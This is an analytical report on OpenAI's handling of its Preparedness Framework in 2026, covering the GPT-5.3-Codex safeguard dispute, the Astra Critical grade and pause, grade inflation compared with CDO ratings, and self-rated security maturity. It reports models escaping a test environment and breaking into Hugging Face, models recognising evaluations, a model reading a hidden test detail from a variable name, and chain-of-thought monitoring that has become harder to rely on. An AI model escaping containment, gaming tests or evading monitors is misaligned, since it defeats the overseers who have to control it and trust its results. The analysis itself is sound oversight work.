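In February 2026, OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. This was the first test of the rule that large-scale use inside the company requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its operators' intentions).

The dispute is about whether this duty depends on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. Four passages of the framework are relevant to this dispute.

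| Passage | Content, in paraphrase | Role of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High: safeguards | Require safeguards against misalignment, at the High standard, for large-scale internal deployment | None mentioned |
| Cybersecurity, High: associated risk | Automation could favour attackers; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk | A condition of the second risk |
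| Research list: long-range autonomy | If a model is High or Critical in any graded area, require a misalignment safeguards report | The subject of the entry |
| Appendix on misaligned models | OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it cannot act autonomously, and support this with tests of long-range autonomy | Its absence is one of five possible arguments |

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had such autonomy, or that it was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

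OpenAI also admitted its evidence was limited. It had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and no threshold for it, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this would be inadequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, because such monitoring cannot prevent harm.

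OpenAI had a practical interest in the narrower reading. Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. Limiting internal use until OpenAI had monitors that could block the model's actions would have slowed the company's own research.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore also California's new AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law with latest model release*). The group said OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked autonomy, since an older, weaker OpenAI model led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI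 should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In his view, OpenAI was claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

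### Which reading the text supports

OpenAI's best argument is that safeguards exist to counter a risk, and they have little to prevent if a model cannot act alone for long. The only risk in the High cybersecurity entry that comes from the model itself depends on long-range autonomy. OpenAI also titled the column of duties "guidelines", which suggests some flexibility.

But the appendix already covers models that lack autonomy. It lets OpenAI cite that lack, with test results as evidence, to show that it has met the requirement. Under OpenAI's February reading, a lack of autonomy instead removes the requirement, so the company never has to make the case in a report. This mattered because OpenAI had no robust test to cite.

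The entry on the research list is also a problem for OpenAI because, read literally, it requires a misalignment report for any model graded High in any category. That includes every model OpenAI has treated as High in biology since July 2025. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the entry is about long-range autonomy and applies only to models that have it. But the entry would then already cover a model with both long-range autonomy and a High cyber grade, so the separate duty in the cybersecurity entry would add very little unless it also applied to models without such autonomy.

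The definitions overlap too. A model can be rated High in cybersecurity because it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate such operations, so it is hard to see how it could dismiss the possibility that the model could carry out a cyberattack without human direction.

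Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin about the wording and added that even if the duty depends on autonomy, a developer that cannot rule out autonomy should treat the model as having it. OpenAI had used this reasoning for cyber risk, where uncertainty was enough to grade the model High, but in the same document it treated uncertainty about autonomy as grounds for avoiding the safeguards.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and OpenAI's simulated networks had no active defenders. OpenAI may well have been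 right that the model was too limited to threaten its systems, but it had not shown this in the way its framework required.

The text supports the critics, though it is not quite unambiguous, since readers have to combine several passages to see why the narrower reading fails. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published long before the dispute, praised the new framework for prominently including misalignment during internal deployment. That prominence would be odd if OpenAI's main duty on the subject were to wait for an autonomy test it had not built.

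OpenAI announced its interpretation on the day the duty would first have applied, almost ten months after it published the rule. It could have amended the rule before the release. It could also have written the misalignment report, argued that the model lacked autonomy and admitted that the evidence was weak. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the shortcoming in its monitoring, which gave its critics much of their case. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the law awkwardly punishes a company for making a good commitment and being honest about missing it.

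### The reading becomes a precedent

OpenAI applied the narrower reading again to its next model. In the March 2026 system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, it cited a lack of long-range autonomy as a reason not to require stronger safeguards. Its evidence was TerminalBench and the limited coherence it had observed while monitoring internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that critics said should itself have been deployed with stronger safeguards.

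In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation into the allegation, and Gallagher pointed out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already graded Sol as High in cybersecurity, and the models reportedly worked independently for days. They therefore seemed to meet both conditions of OpenAI's own reading. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*

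OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company was better protected against its customers' use of the models than against its own, the kind of gap the disputed duty addresses. However, the framework does not define "large-scale internal deployment", so a test may not count.

It is also uncertain whether a broader reading in February would have prevented the break-in. Within weeks of the incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring that could interrupt a model, so it could probably have built something similar in the five months before. It has also acted on such risks at other times. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards.

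### Astra and the duty to halt development

The break-in also raised the question of whether OpenAI already had a Critical model. Calvin and Johnston thought the models involved appeared to meet the threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston acknowledged that this was disputable, because one way to reach Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", which might mean a model must show it can take deep control of an operating system.

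OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the grade. On 7 August it said it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High, but it did not name the unreleased model.

A Critical grade would have required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards "that would meet a Critical standard". Astra, which had no part in the break-in, was the first model to test this requirement.

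On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical grade for Astra, and announced this the next day. On 18 August it described several pauses and said it would rewrite the framework. It restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it graded Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, found its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

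OpenAI's announcements describe five kinds of pause.

| What OpenAI paused | Apparent reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in | A limited route for running code returned "fairly quickly"; other work resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
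| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both the break-in and Astra's possible grade | Until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra's possible grade | From 7 August; many workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not stated separately | Still paused on 1 September |

OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the break-in, so the grade probably did not cause it. The company disclosed the break-in in the week ending 25 July. If the pause had started by then, it was over by about 7 August, when OpenAI first said Astra might be Critical. The clearest effects of the grade were a separate pause on Astra work that did not meet the new controls and an extra rule to monitor all use of the model with tools.

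OpenAI therefore halted only some development. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, including some work involving Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards and that its framework required this, but the framework required a halt.

### Whether OpenAI met the condition for continuing

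OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the duty to halt had not yet begun, because Astra's grade was not confirmed until September. This fits poorly with the company's decision in February to apply the High grade to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule that grade out. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, although it uses the word "halt" only for models graded Critical.

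The second defence is stronger and depends on the word "specified". Under the framework, the halt lasts until OpenAI has decided what the safeguards must be, even if it has not finished building them. If OpenAI had decided on the new controls by 7 August, it only needed to stop work that did not meet them, which is what it announced that day.

The later announcements make this defence less convincing. On 18 August OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since the break-in defining stronger security requirements and starting to implement them. On 1 September it wrote that it had held back larger runs while it "established higher bars" for their training environment. It was apparently still setting some of the standards while smaller-scale training continued. An exception for safety tests and small experiments during a halt would make the framework easier to defend, but OpenAI didn't write one.

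Neither OpenAI's framework nor any of its three announcements from 7 August to 1 September contained a Critical standard. The framework's lists of safeguards and security practices are for High models. The framework does not require publication, so an internal standard would satisfy its wording, but outsiders could not check whether Astra met it.

The September announcement described Astra's safeguards in detail. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at these rates, the chance of at least one success would be about 59% with Astra and more than 99% with Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including filters and action against suspicious accounts. Even so, the improvement over Sol does not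 show whether 91.5% is enough for a Critical model, which a standard would specify.

OpenAI based its decision to release on the framework's more general test, which applies to both High and Critical models and requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The duty to halt called for a standard specific to Critical, and OpenAI did not explain how it had met that condition. In Astra's case, the narrow reading was to treat a finding that the safeguards were sufficient as if it also met the separate requirement to specify a standard.

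### Did the grade work?

The favourable view is that the grade served its purpose. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay may have been the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI disclosed its suspicion within a day and promised tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It said its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research.

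The safeguards also changed substantially. In February, OpenAI had only after-the-fact monitoring of internal use and argued that the framework did not require more. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions and monitoring among the restrictions on Astra. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its most advanced hacking abilities. During training and testing, the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

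Critics can reply that OpenAI did not spend even a day under a confirmed Critical grade before it declared the safeguards good enough. Its staff might have reached both conclusions honestly, since they had been working on the safeguards for weeks. But OpenAI wanted to release Astra and also decided when to confirm the grade, which it did once it was ready for the release. Outside readers cannot tell whether an earlier confirmation would have forced a longer halt.

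Some evidence for the safeguards is also weaker than it appears. OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research had found that GPT-5.4 Thinking often recognised when it was being evaluated.

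The monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in how well this reasoning can be monitored. This made one of the main safeguards less reliable just as OpenAI came to need it more, though the monitors also examine the model's actions and internal activity.

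The grade led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra and strengthen the model's protection before release. These steps fell short of the wording, and the Hugging Face break-in accounts for part of the delay. OpenAI still behaved better than it had with GPT-5.3-Codex, when its interpretation let it avoid the disputed safeguards altogether. But it was more open about the wording in February, when it admitted that its practice differed from what readers might expect. In its August and September announcements, it did not acknowledge any difference between halting development and slowing it.

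The duty may also do little to constrain OpenAI on later models. Once OpenAI has specified safeguards for one Critical model, it can argue that it has met the condition for the next. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. By November, a second released model had the same grade as Astra, and the instruction to halt still applied.

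## Grades that drift or stop distinguishing between models

Rating inflation can occur even if a developer never edits its definitions or narrows its duties, because the people who apply the definitions can become more lenient over the years. Each decision can look reasonable beside the previous one, so checking models one at a time may not reveal the drift.

Real improvement and grade inflation can both increase the share of top grades. Suppose an agency gives its top grade to 20 of 100 bonds one year and to 60 of 100 a decade later. If about 1% of top-graded bonds default in both periods, the bonds have become safer. If the default rate among them has risen to 5%, either the agency has relaxed its standards or the economy has worsened.

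Saturation is also easy to mistake for inflation. A scale saturates when every case falls into one category, so readers can't use the grades to compare cases. If every pupil in a school gets an A, the scale is saturated whether the teachers are lenient or the pupils are brilliant.

Unlike a credit scale, OpenAI's scale puts the favourable grades at the bottom. Grade inflation would therefore mean that OpenAI gives a lower grade to a model it would once have graded High.

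### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-documented case of rating inflation involves collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To create a CDO, a bank pooled loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first, so the top one was safe as long as the tranches beneath it were large enough to absorb them. A rating agency decided how large the top tranche could be and still earn AAA, the highest grade.

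Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) compared one major agency's ratings of 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 with the output of the agency's own model. The figures here come from the 2009 draft. The model was fairly standard, since its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation Griffin and Tang built. But the model's results had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA, because the agency adjusted the results afterwards. Of those adjustments, 84% were upward, and the average adjustment enlarged the AAA tranche by 12.1 percentage points of the deal.

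The agency raised the AAA share most for the deals that looked worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA and the agency added another 26.8 points, for a total of 69.4%. This shrank the cushion beneath the AAA tranche from 57.4% of the deal to 30.6%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing and the AAA share was 85.3%. The gap between the two groups was about 43 points in the model but only 16 points in the agency's ratings, so the inflation also made good and bad deals harder to tell apart.

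The agency was also lenient in applying its published default standards. Until the end of March 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, the lowest investment-grade letter rating, and been worth about 20% less.

Some of this looks more like constant leniency than drift, because the agency failed to meet its own default standard throughout the decade before April 2007. The adjustments fit the definition of inflation better, since Griffin and Tang describe them in the published article as producing increasingly large AAA tranches.

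Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons an agency might have to overrule its model, including the manager's experience, insurance and extra collateral, and none explained the adjustments. Larger adjustments also predicted more downgrades by July 2009. If the analysts had spotted strengths that the model missed, the deals they adjusted most should have held up about as well as the others.

The agencies blamed a housing crash that almost nobody had foreseen. The scale of the collapse partly supports this defence. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities in 2007 and 2008, and a housing crash would have hurt even strictly rated debt. But a crash does not explain why the most generously adjusted deals did worst. The president of Standard & Poor's also told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and regulators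 who examined more than two million emails found only a few embarrassing ones. Ratings could still have been inflated without misconduct, because many analysts could each have made a small concession in good faith.

### The agencies' incentives and a developer's

The bank selling a CDO paid for its rating, and the sale usually depended on getting a particular grade. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the model's likely result before they applied. The bank and the agency could then discuss the assumptions. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee and try another agency. The agency therefore used its discretion at the end, when everybody knew the model's result and the grade the deal required.

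Competition seems to have made this worse. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. It also found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, which is hard to explain if banks were simply picking the more lenient agency. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, however, found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded early, and treated this as suggestive evidence that banks shopped around. Both could be right, since one study measured defaults and the other measured early downgrades.

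Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same credit rating agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department. Changes in the collateral, long gaps between reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to lose their ratings later.

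A developer that grades itself has the same discretion at the final step. Its conflict of interest is more direct than a rating agency's because it is rating its own product.

Other parts of the mechanism apply less well to AI developers. A developer has no rival raters to compete with. A bank often could not complete a sale without a AAA rating, whereas OpenAI can sell a model graded High once it has suitable safeguards, so the pressure to grade leniently should ease after the first model reaches a new grade.

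### OpenAI's grades from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's system cards give the following grades. "Below High" replaced the low and medium grades in April 2025. In the first two rows, the biology grade also covers nuclear and radiological threats, and the last column shows the broader model autonomy grade.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Low | Low | Low |
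| o1 (December 2024) | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3 (April 2025) | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | High | High | Below High |
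| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI's biology grade has stayed at High since the *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025. A month later OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High too, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives this grade even to Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

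Information theory can measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. The eight models from ChatGPT agent onwards split three, two and three across the possible cyber grades, so a model's cyber grade supplies about 1.6 bits. The self-improvement grade supplies about 0.5 bits, because only one of the eight reached High. The biology grade supplies none, because all eight received the same grade.

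The scorecard rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol "High", but their test results differ. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test. On a test of rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers, a version of Astra without biological safeguards reached 83% of the published performance, while Sol reached 69%.

The High grade may still be right, because it covers everything up to Critical and Astra was well short of Critical in biology. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reports four tests for the Critical threshold. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will package. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against a provisional threshold of 0.600. In another, on how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and Sol 0.30, against a threshold of 0.60. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capability rather than a clear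 step up. The biology grade has therefore stopped distinguishing between models, but there is no sign that OpenAI has become more lenient.

Saturation can still affect how closely people look at a rating. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved Critical in biology but was not confident, and would have worried more if they had not already been Critical in cybersecurity. Being less worried for that reason makes some sense for safeguards that protect against both dangers, such as security against theft, but less for safeguards specific to biology.

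### Could anyone detect a lenient drift?

OpenAI's grades have never become milder, apart from o1's medium, which has no equivalent on the newer scale. This doesn't rule out inflation, because the models have improved so quickly. For example, models that start at 50 points and gain 10 a year would reach a High threshold of 70 in two years. If evaluators relaxed their standards by 4 points a year, the models would take three years and four months. Grades would still rise, only later, and outsiders don't know when the stricter grade was due.

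Improving a test can accidentally inflate grades. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says it removed trivial tasks from its capture-the-flag set in July 2025. Suppose a set has 100 tasks, 20 of them trivial, and a model solves all the trivial ones and 50 of the rest. It scores 70%. Without the trivial tasks, it scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If the threshold stays at 65%, the model drops below it without having changed. OpenAI would have had to lower the threshold to keep the standard constant, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

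By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. It had also replaced its self-improvement tests. One was nearing saturation, and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one lowers scores, while removing impossible questions raises them, so readers cannot tell from the new scores alone how the standard changed.

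OpenAI's comparison figures in biology became slightly more lenient during 2026. In February, it compared its models' virology scores with the median expert's 22.1%. By September, it was using 31%, the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a test of fixing laboratory protocols, it gave both a median of 42% and a higher baseline of 54% in February, but only the 54% in September. Astra scored 45% on this test, with refusals counted as successes. It therefore passed three of the four tests for High, but would have passed all four with the 42% baseline.

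This is weak evidence of inflation. OpenAI may never have used the medians as thresholds, and it treated Astra as High anyway. OpenAI's handling of refusals also made the assessment stricter, since Astra would have passed only two of the four tests on its raw scores.

OpenAI handled the biology tests for Critical better. It retired two of them but first ran both on Astra. Astra scored 0% on one, where the old threshold was 30%, and 11% on the other, where it was 90%. The retired tests and their replacements put Astra in the same grade, so the switch didn't make its grade milder. The retired tests had flaws, however. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out a hidden detail of one test from a variable's name.

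Leniency would be hardest to spot in the self-improvement column, because ten of the eleven models were graded below High while their abilities grew enormously. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. The model scored 78%, equivalent to 32 bugs, which OpenAI said was below its threshold for High. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI graded GPT-6.2 Astra High. The later grade suggests that OpenAI was not determined to avoid High grades in this column, but it doesn't show whether a stricter evaluator would have assigned one sooner.

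Readers may not realise that the standard can change. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a critical blog post, attributes the definition of Critical to the framework of late 2023, but the wording it paraphrases dates from April 2025. OpenAI may have encouraged the mistake. When it announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical grade for Astra, it stressed that it had first published its framework in December 2023, well before models had such abilities.

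### Severe grades as advertising

Customers also take a severe grade as a sign that a model is powerful. If that publicity is valuable enough, a developer has a reason to exaggerate the danger. In the earlier example, a milder grade worth 8 units gave developers a reason to understate the risk of models up to 4 points above the line. If the severe grade brings publicity worth 3 units, the net gain from the milder grade falls to 5 units and the range narrows to about 3.2 points. If the publicity is worth 10 units, the developer prefers the severe grade by 2 units and will push models up to 2 points below the line over it.

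OpenAI has sometimes announced a severe grade before assigning it. In January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would soon reach High in cybersecurity and promised a series of launches for Codex, its coding product. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February, and Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). The system card called the grade a precaution. Leaving that caveat out made the model sound more capable, though a short post has little room for caveats.

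An early announcement also puts pressure on the later rating decision. Once the chief executive has said that a High rating is coming, a model rated lower may look like a disappointment. But the announcement also gives security teams time to prepare and makes it awkward for the company to quietly release a dangerous model under a lower grade. OpenAI said it made its August announcement about Astra to be transparent with the public and security experts.

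OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows more clearly that dangerous abilities can help sell a model. Its opening paragraph promotes Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, alongside its results in mathematics and office work. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model's training data included old flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory.

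But the page also shows why the grade itself may add little publicity. A developer can advertise the test scores whatever grade it assigns, without having to restrict a product. The grade adds publicity only to the extent that "Critical" impresses people more than a test score of 100%.

Critics also object to the restrictions that come with a severe grade. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* complains that everyone now has a model they are "not allowed to use". OpenAI reserves the strongest hacking abilities for customers it has vetted, so a severe grade gives it a respectable reason to choose who gets them, which is real power even if the company uses it well.

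The argument in OpenAI's defence is that these restrictions cost money. Goldman reports that OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to automate GPT-5.3-Codex at scale, and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. OpenAI's framework also lists vetted access as a possible safeguard, so the company did not invent it for the launch. EconoTimes notes that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it cut Astra's prices and tightened cyber safeguards that could hinder legitimate security testing. A company trying to profit from artificial scarcity would be more likely to raise its prices.

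Outside testing leaves some room to argue that Astra's Critical grade was too severe. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The case for Critical therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own expert tests of a browser and an operating system. Those results were strong, and the grade contributed to expensive pauses in OpenAI's research. Publicity has probably influenced how OpenAI announces its severe grades more than whether it assigns them.

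### Data that would reveal inflation

A developer can detect drift as well as redefinition by keeping an unchanged copy of an old model and grading it again whenever the tests or standards change. A higher grade would be harder to interpret than a lower one, because better elicitation might have revealed abilities the developer had missed. The older models in OpenAI's comparisons don't serve this purpose well, because their scores may come from later versions, as OpenAI warns. OpenAI also changed how it scored ExploitBench between Sol's card and Astra's, which slightly raised the results.

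Researchers could also repeat Griffin and Tang's comparison if developers published the grade implied by their tests next to the final one. If the final grades reflect honest judgement, they should be higher than the tests imply in some cases and lower in others. With 20 independent departures, a bias as strong as the rating agency's 84% would be detected about nine times in ten at the 5% significance level. Collecting 20 might take years, because OpenAI makes only three such decisions per model and most final grades probably match the tests. A second opinion from staff with no stake in the launch, like the one the surveillance department gave on CDOs, would supply evidence sooner.

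Defaults and downgrades eventually exposed the inflated credit ratings. A record of serious incidents by grade would be the equivalent for AI. If models below High repeatedly enabled the kind of harm that High describes, the grading would have been too lenient. An absence of harm from High models would be much weaker evidence that the grading was too strict, because their safeguards may have prevented it. Models that anyone can download would be more informative, since users can remove the safeguards. If such models matched the test scores of a High model and circulated for years without enabling severe harm, OpenAI's threshold would start to look too strict.

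## Self-awarded maturity levels for safeguards and processes

A high level on a maturity scale, which rates how an organisation does a job, nearly always makes a developer look good, while a severe risk grade does so only in some circumstances.

On a typical five-level scale, a company is at level 1 (ad hoc) if it cancels departing employees' access to its computers only when someone remembers. At level 2, each team has its own routine for this. At level 3 (defined), the whole company has one written procedure. At level 4, managers measure how quickly staff follow it, and at level 5 (optimised), they use those measurements to improve it.

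These criteria mostly concern documents and procedures. A company whose written procedure takes a month to cancel former employees' access would outrank one that has no procedure but employs a diligent administrator who does it within the hour. A good reason for this is that the administrator may leave. But a company can also reach a higher level by writing procedures while its former employees keep their access.

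### Nine criteria out of ten

Few organisations fit a single level, so someone has to decide how to combine uneven results. Suppose a developer checks ten security practices against the criteria for level 3, and nine meet them. The tenth, a rule that nobody may copy a model's files without a colleague's approval, is only an informal habit and is at level 1.

| Rule for combining the ten ratings | Overall level |
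|---|---|
| Take the lowest | 1 |
| Take the average (2.8) and round down | 2 |
| Take the average and round to the nearest level | 3 |
| Take the most common | 3 |

The lowest rating is the most relevant to theft, because a thief needs only one way in, but the average more fairly measures how much work the developer has done. A developer that picks the rule for combining the ratings after seeing them can therefore choose any of three levels without saying anything false. It can also declare the tenth practice out of scope, which gives level 3 under every rule. Anthropic similarly excluded some insiders from its security standard in May 2025.

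### What AI developers claim about their safeguards

Few AI developers, if any, seem to have published a self-assessment against an established maturity model. Developers make looser claims, for instance that their safeguards meet a standard they wrote themselves or that their security matches a named level.

OpenAI describes its lists of safeguards for the "High standard" as illustrations, not a definitive checklist. For each launch, its staff choose the safeguards, decide how to measure them and set a threshold for how well each must work. The thresholds concern results, which is one advantage over an ordinary maturity scale. But without a fixed list, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met nine criteria out of ten or nine out of fifteen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and argued that nobody could evaluate a level of security from principles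 like OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind's framework refers to security levels from RAND, a research organisation that defined them by the kind of attacker they should stop. An auditor could check whether a company has reached one of these levels without relying on the company's own definition. But naming a level as a target doesn't show that a company has reached it.

Outsiders have had little chance to check such claims. That may soon change, because *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. For now, the best evidence about self-ratings comes from other fields.

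### A defence contractor's score

MORSECORP, an American defence contractor, had to put a list of cybersecurity controls in place and report a score for them. A contractor starts at 110 and loses points for each missing control, down to a minimum of −203.

According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a cybersecurity consultant told it that the score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The reported score was 98% of the way up the scale, while the consultant's was about 20% of the way up.

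This is unusually clear evidence because both scores are for the same company on the same scale. Worsening security is unlikely to explain a fall of 246 points in eighteen months, which would mean losing more than three-quarters of the points available. MORSECORP admitted these facts in the settlement and agreed to pay $4.6 million. The government's claim that the company knowingly charged for work that broke the rules remained an allegation.

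An honest mistake could explain the company's first score, but hardly its failure to correct that score for eleven months after the consultant's warning. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies this as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after a third party gave it a lower one. The company also had money at stake, because its payments depended partly on meeting the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations*, 2025).

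A single case cannot show how common such gaps are. This one became public because of a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. Contractors with accurate scores don't attract such lawsuits, and neither do those whose inflated scores go unreported.

### Government agencies in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales required its agencies to rate themselves each year against a cybersecurity policy, on a five-point scale. The NSW Auditor-General's *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy* checked those ratings at nine agencies. All nine had overstated their maturity on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven could not produce evidence for their ratings on the Essential Eight, a national list of basic security measures.

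Honest mistakes could explain the first result. Suppose each agency mistakenly rates itself too high on 10% of requirements. The chance that an agency makes at least one such mistake in 20 requirements is 88%, and the chance that all nine agencies do is about 31%. To show that the agencies favoured themselves, auditors would also need to count the ratings that were too low. The missing evidence for the Essential Eight is more worrying, although an agency may have a control in place without documenting it.

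Nearly all the agencies admitted to some weakness. According to FST Media, only five of 104 claimed to have reached level three or above on every mandatory requirement. Seven of the nine audited agencies left the standard wording in their formal attestations even though it did not match their situation, but this could have been carelessness as easily as deceit.

Agencies had little reason to rate themselves carefully. iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* reports that the state's cybersecurity office had not audited any self-assessments, although it was supposed to start in 2020–21.

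### Nursing homes' stars

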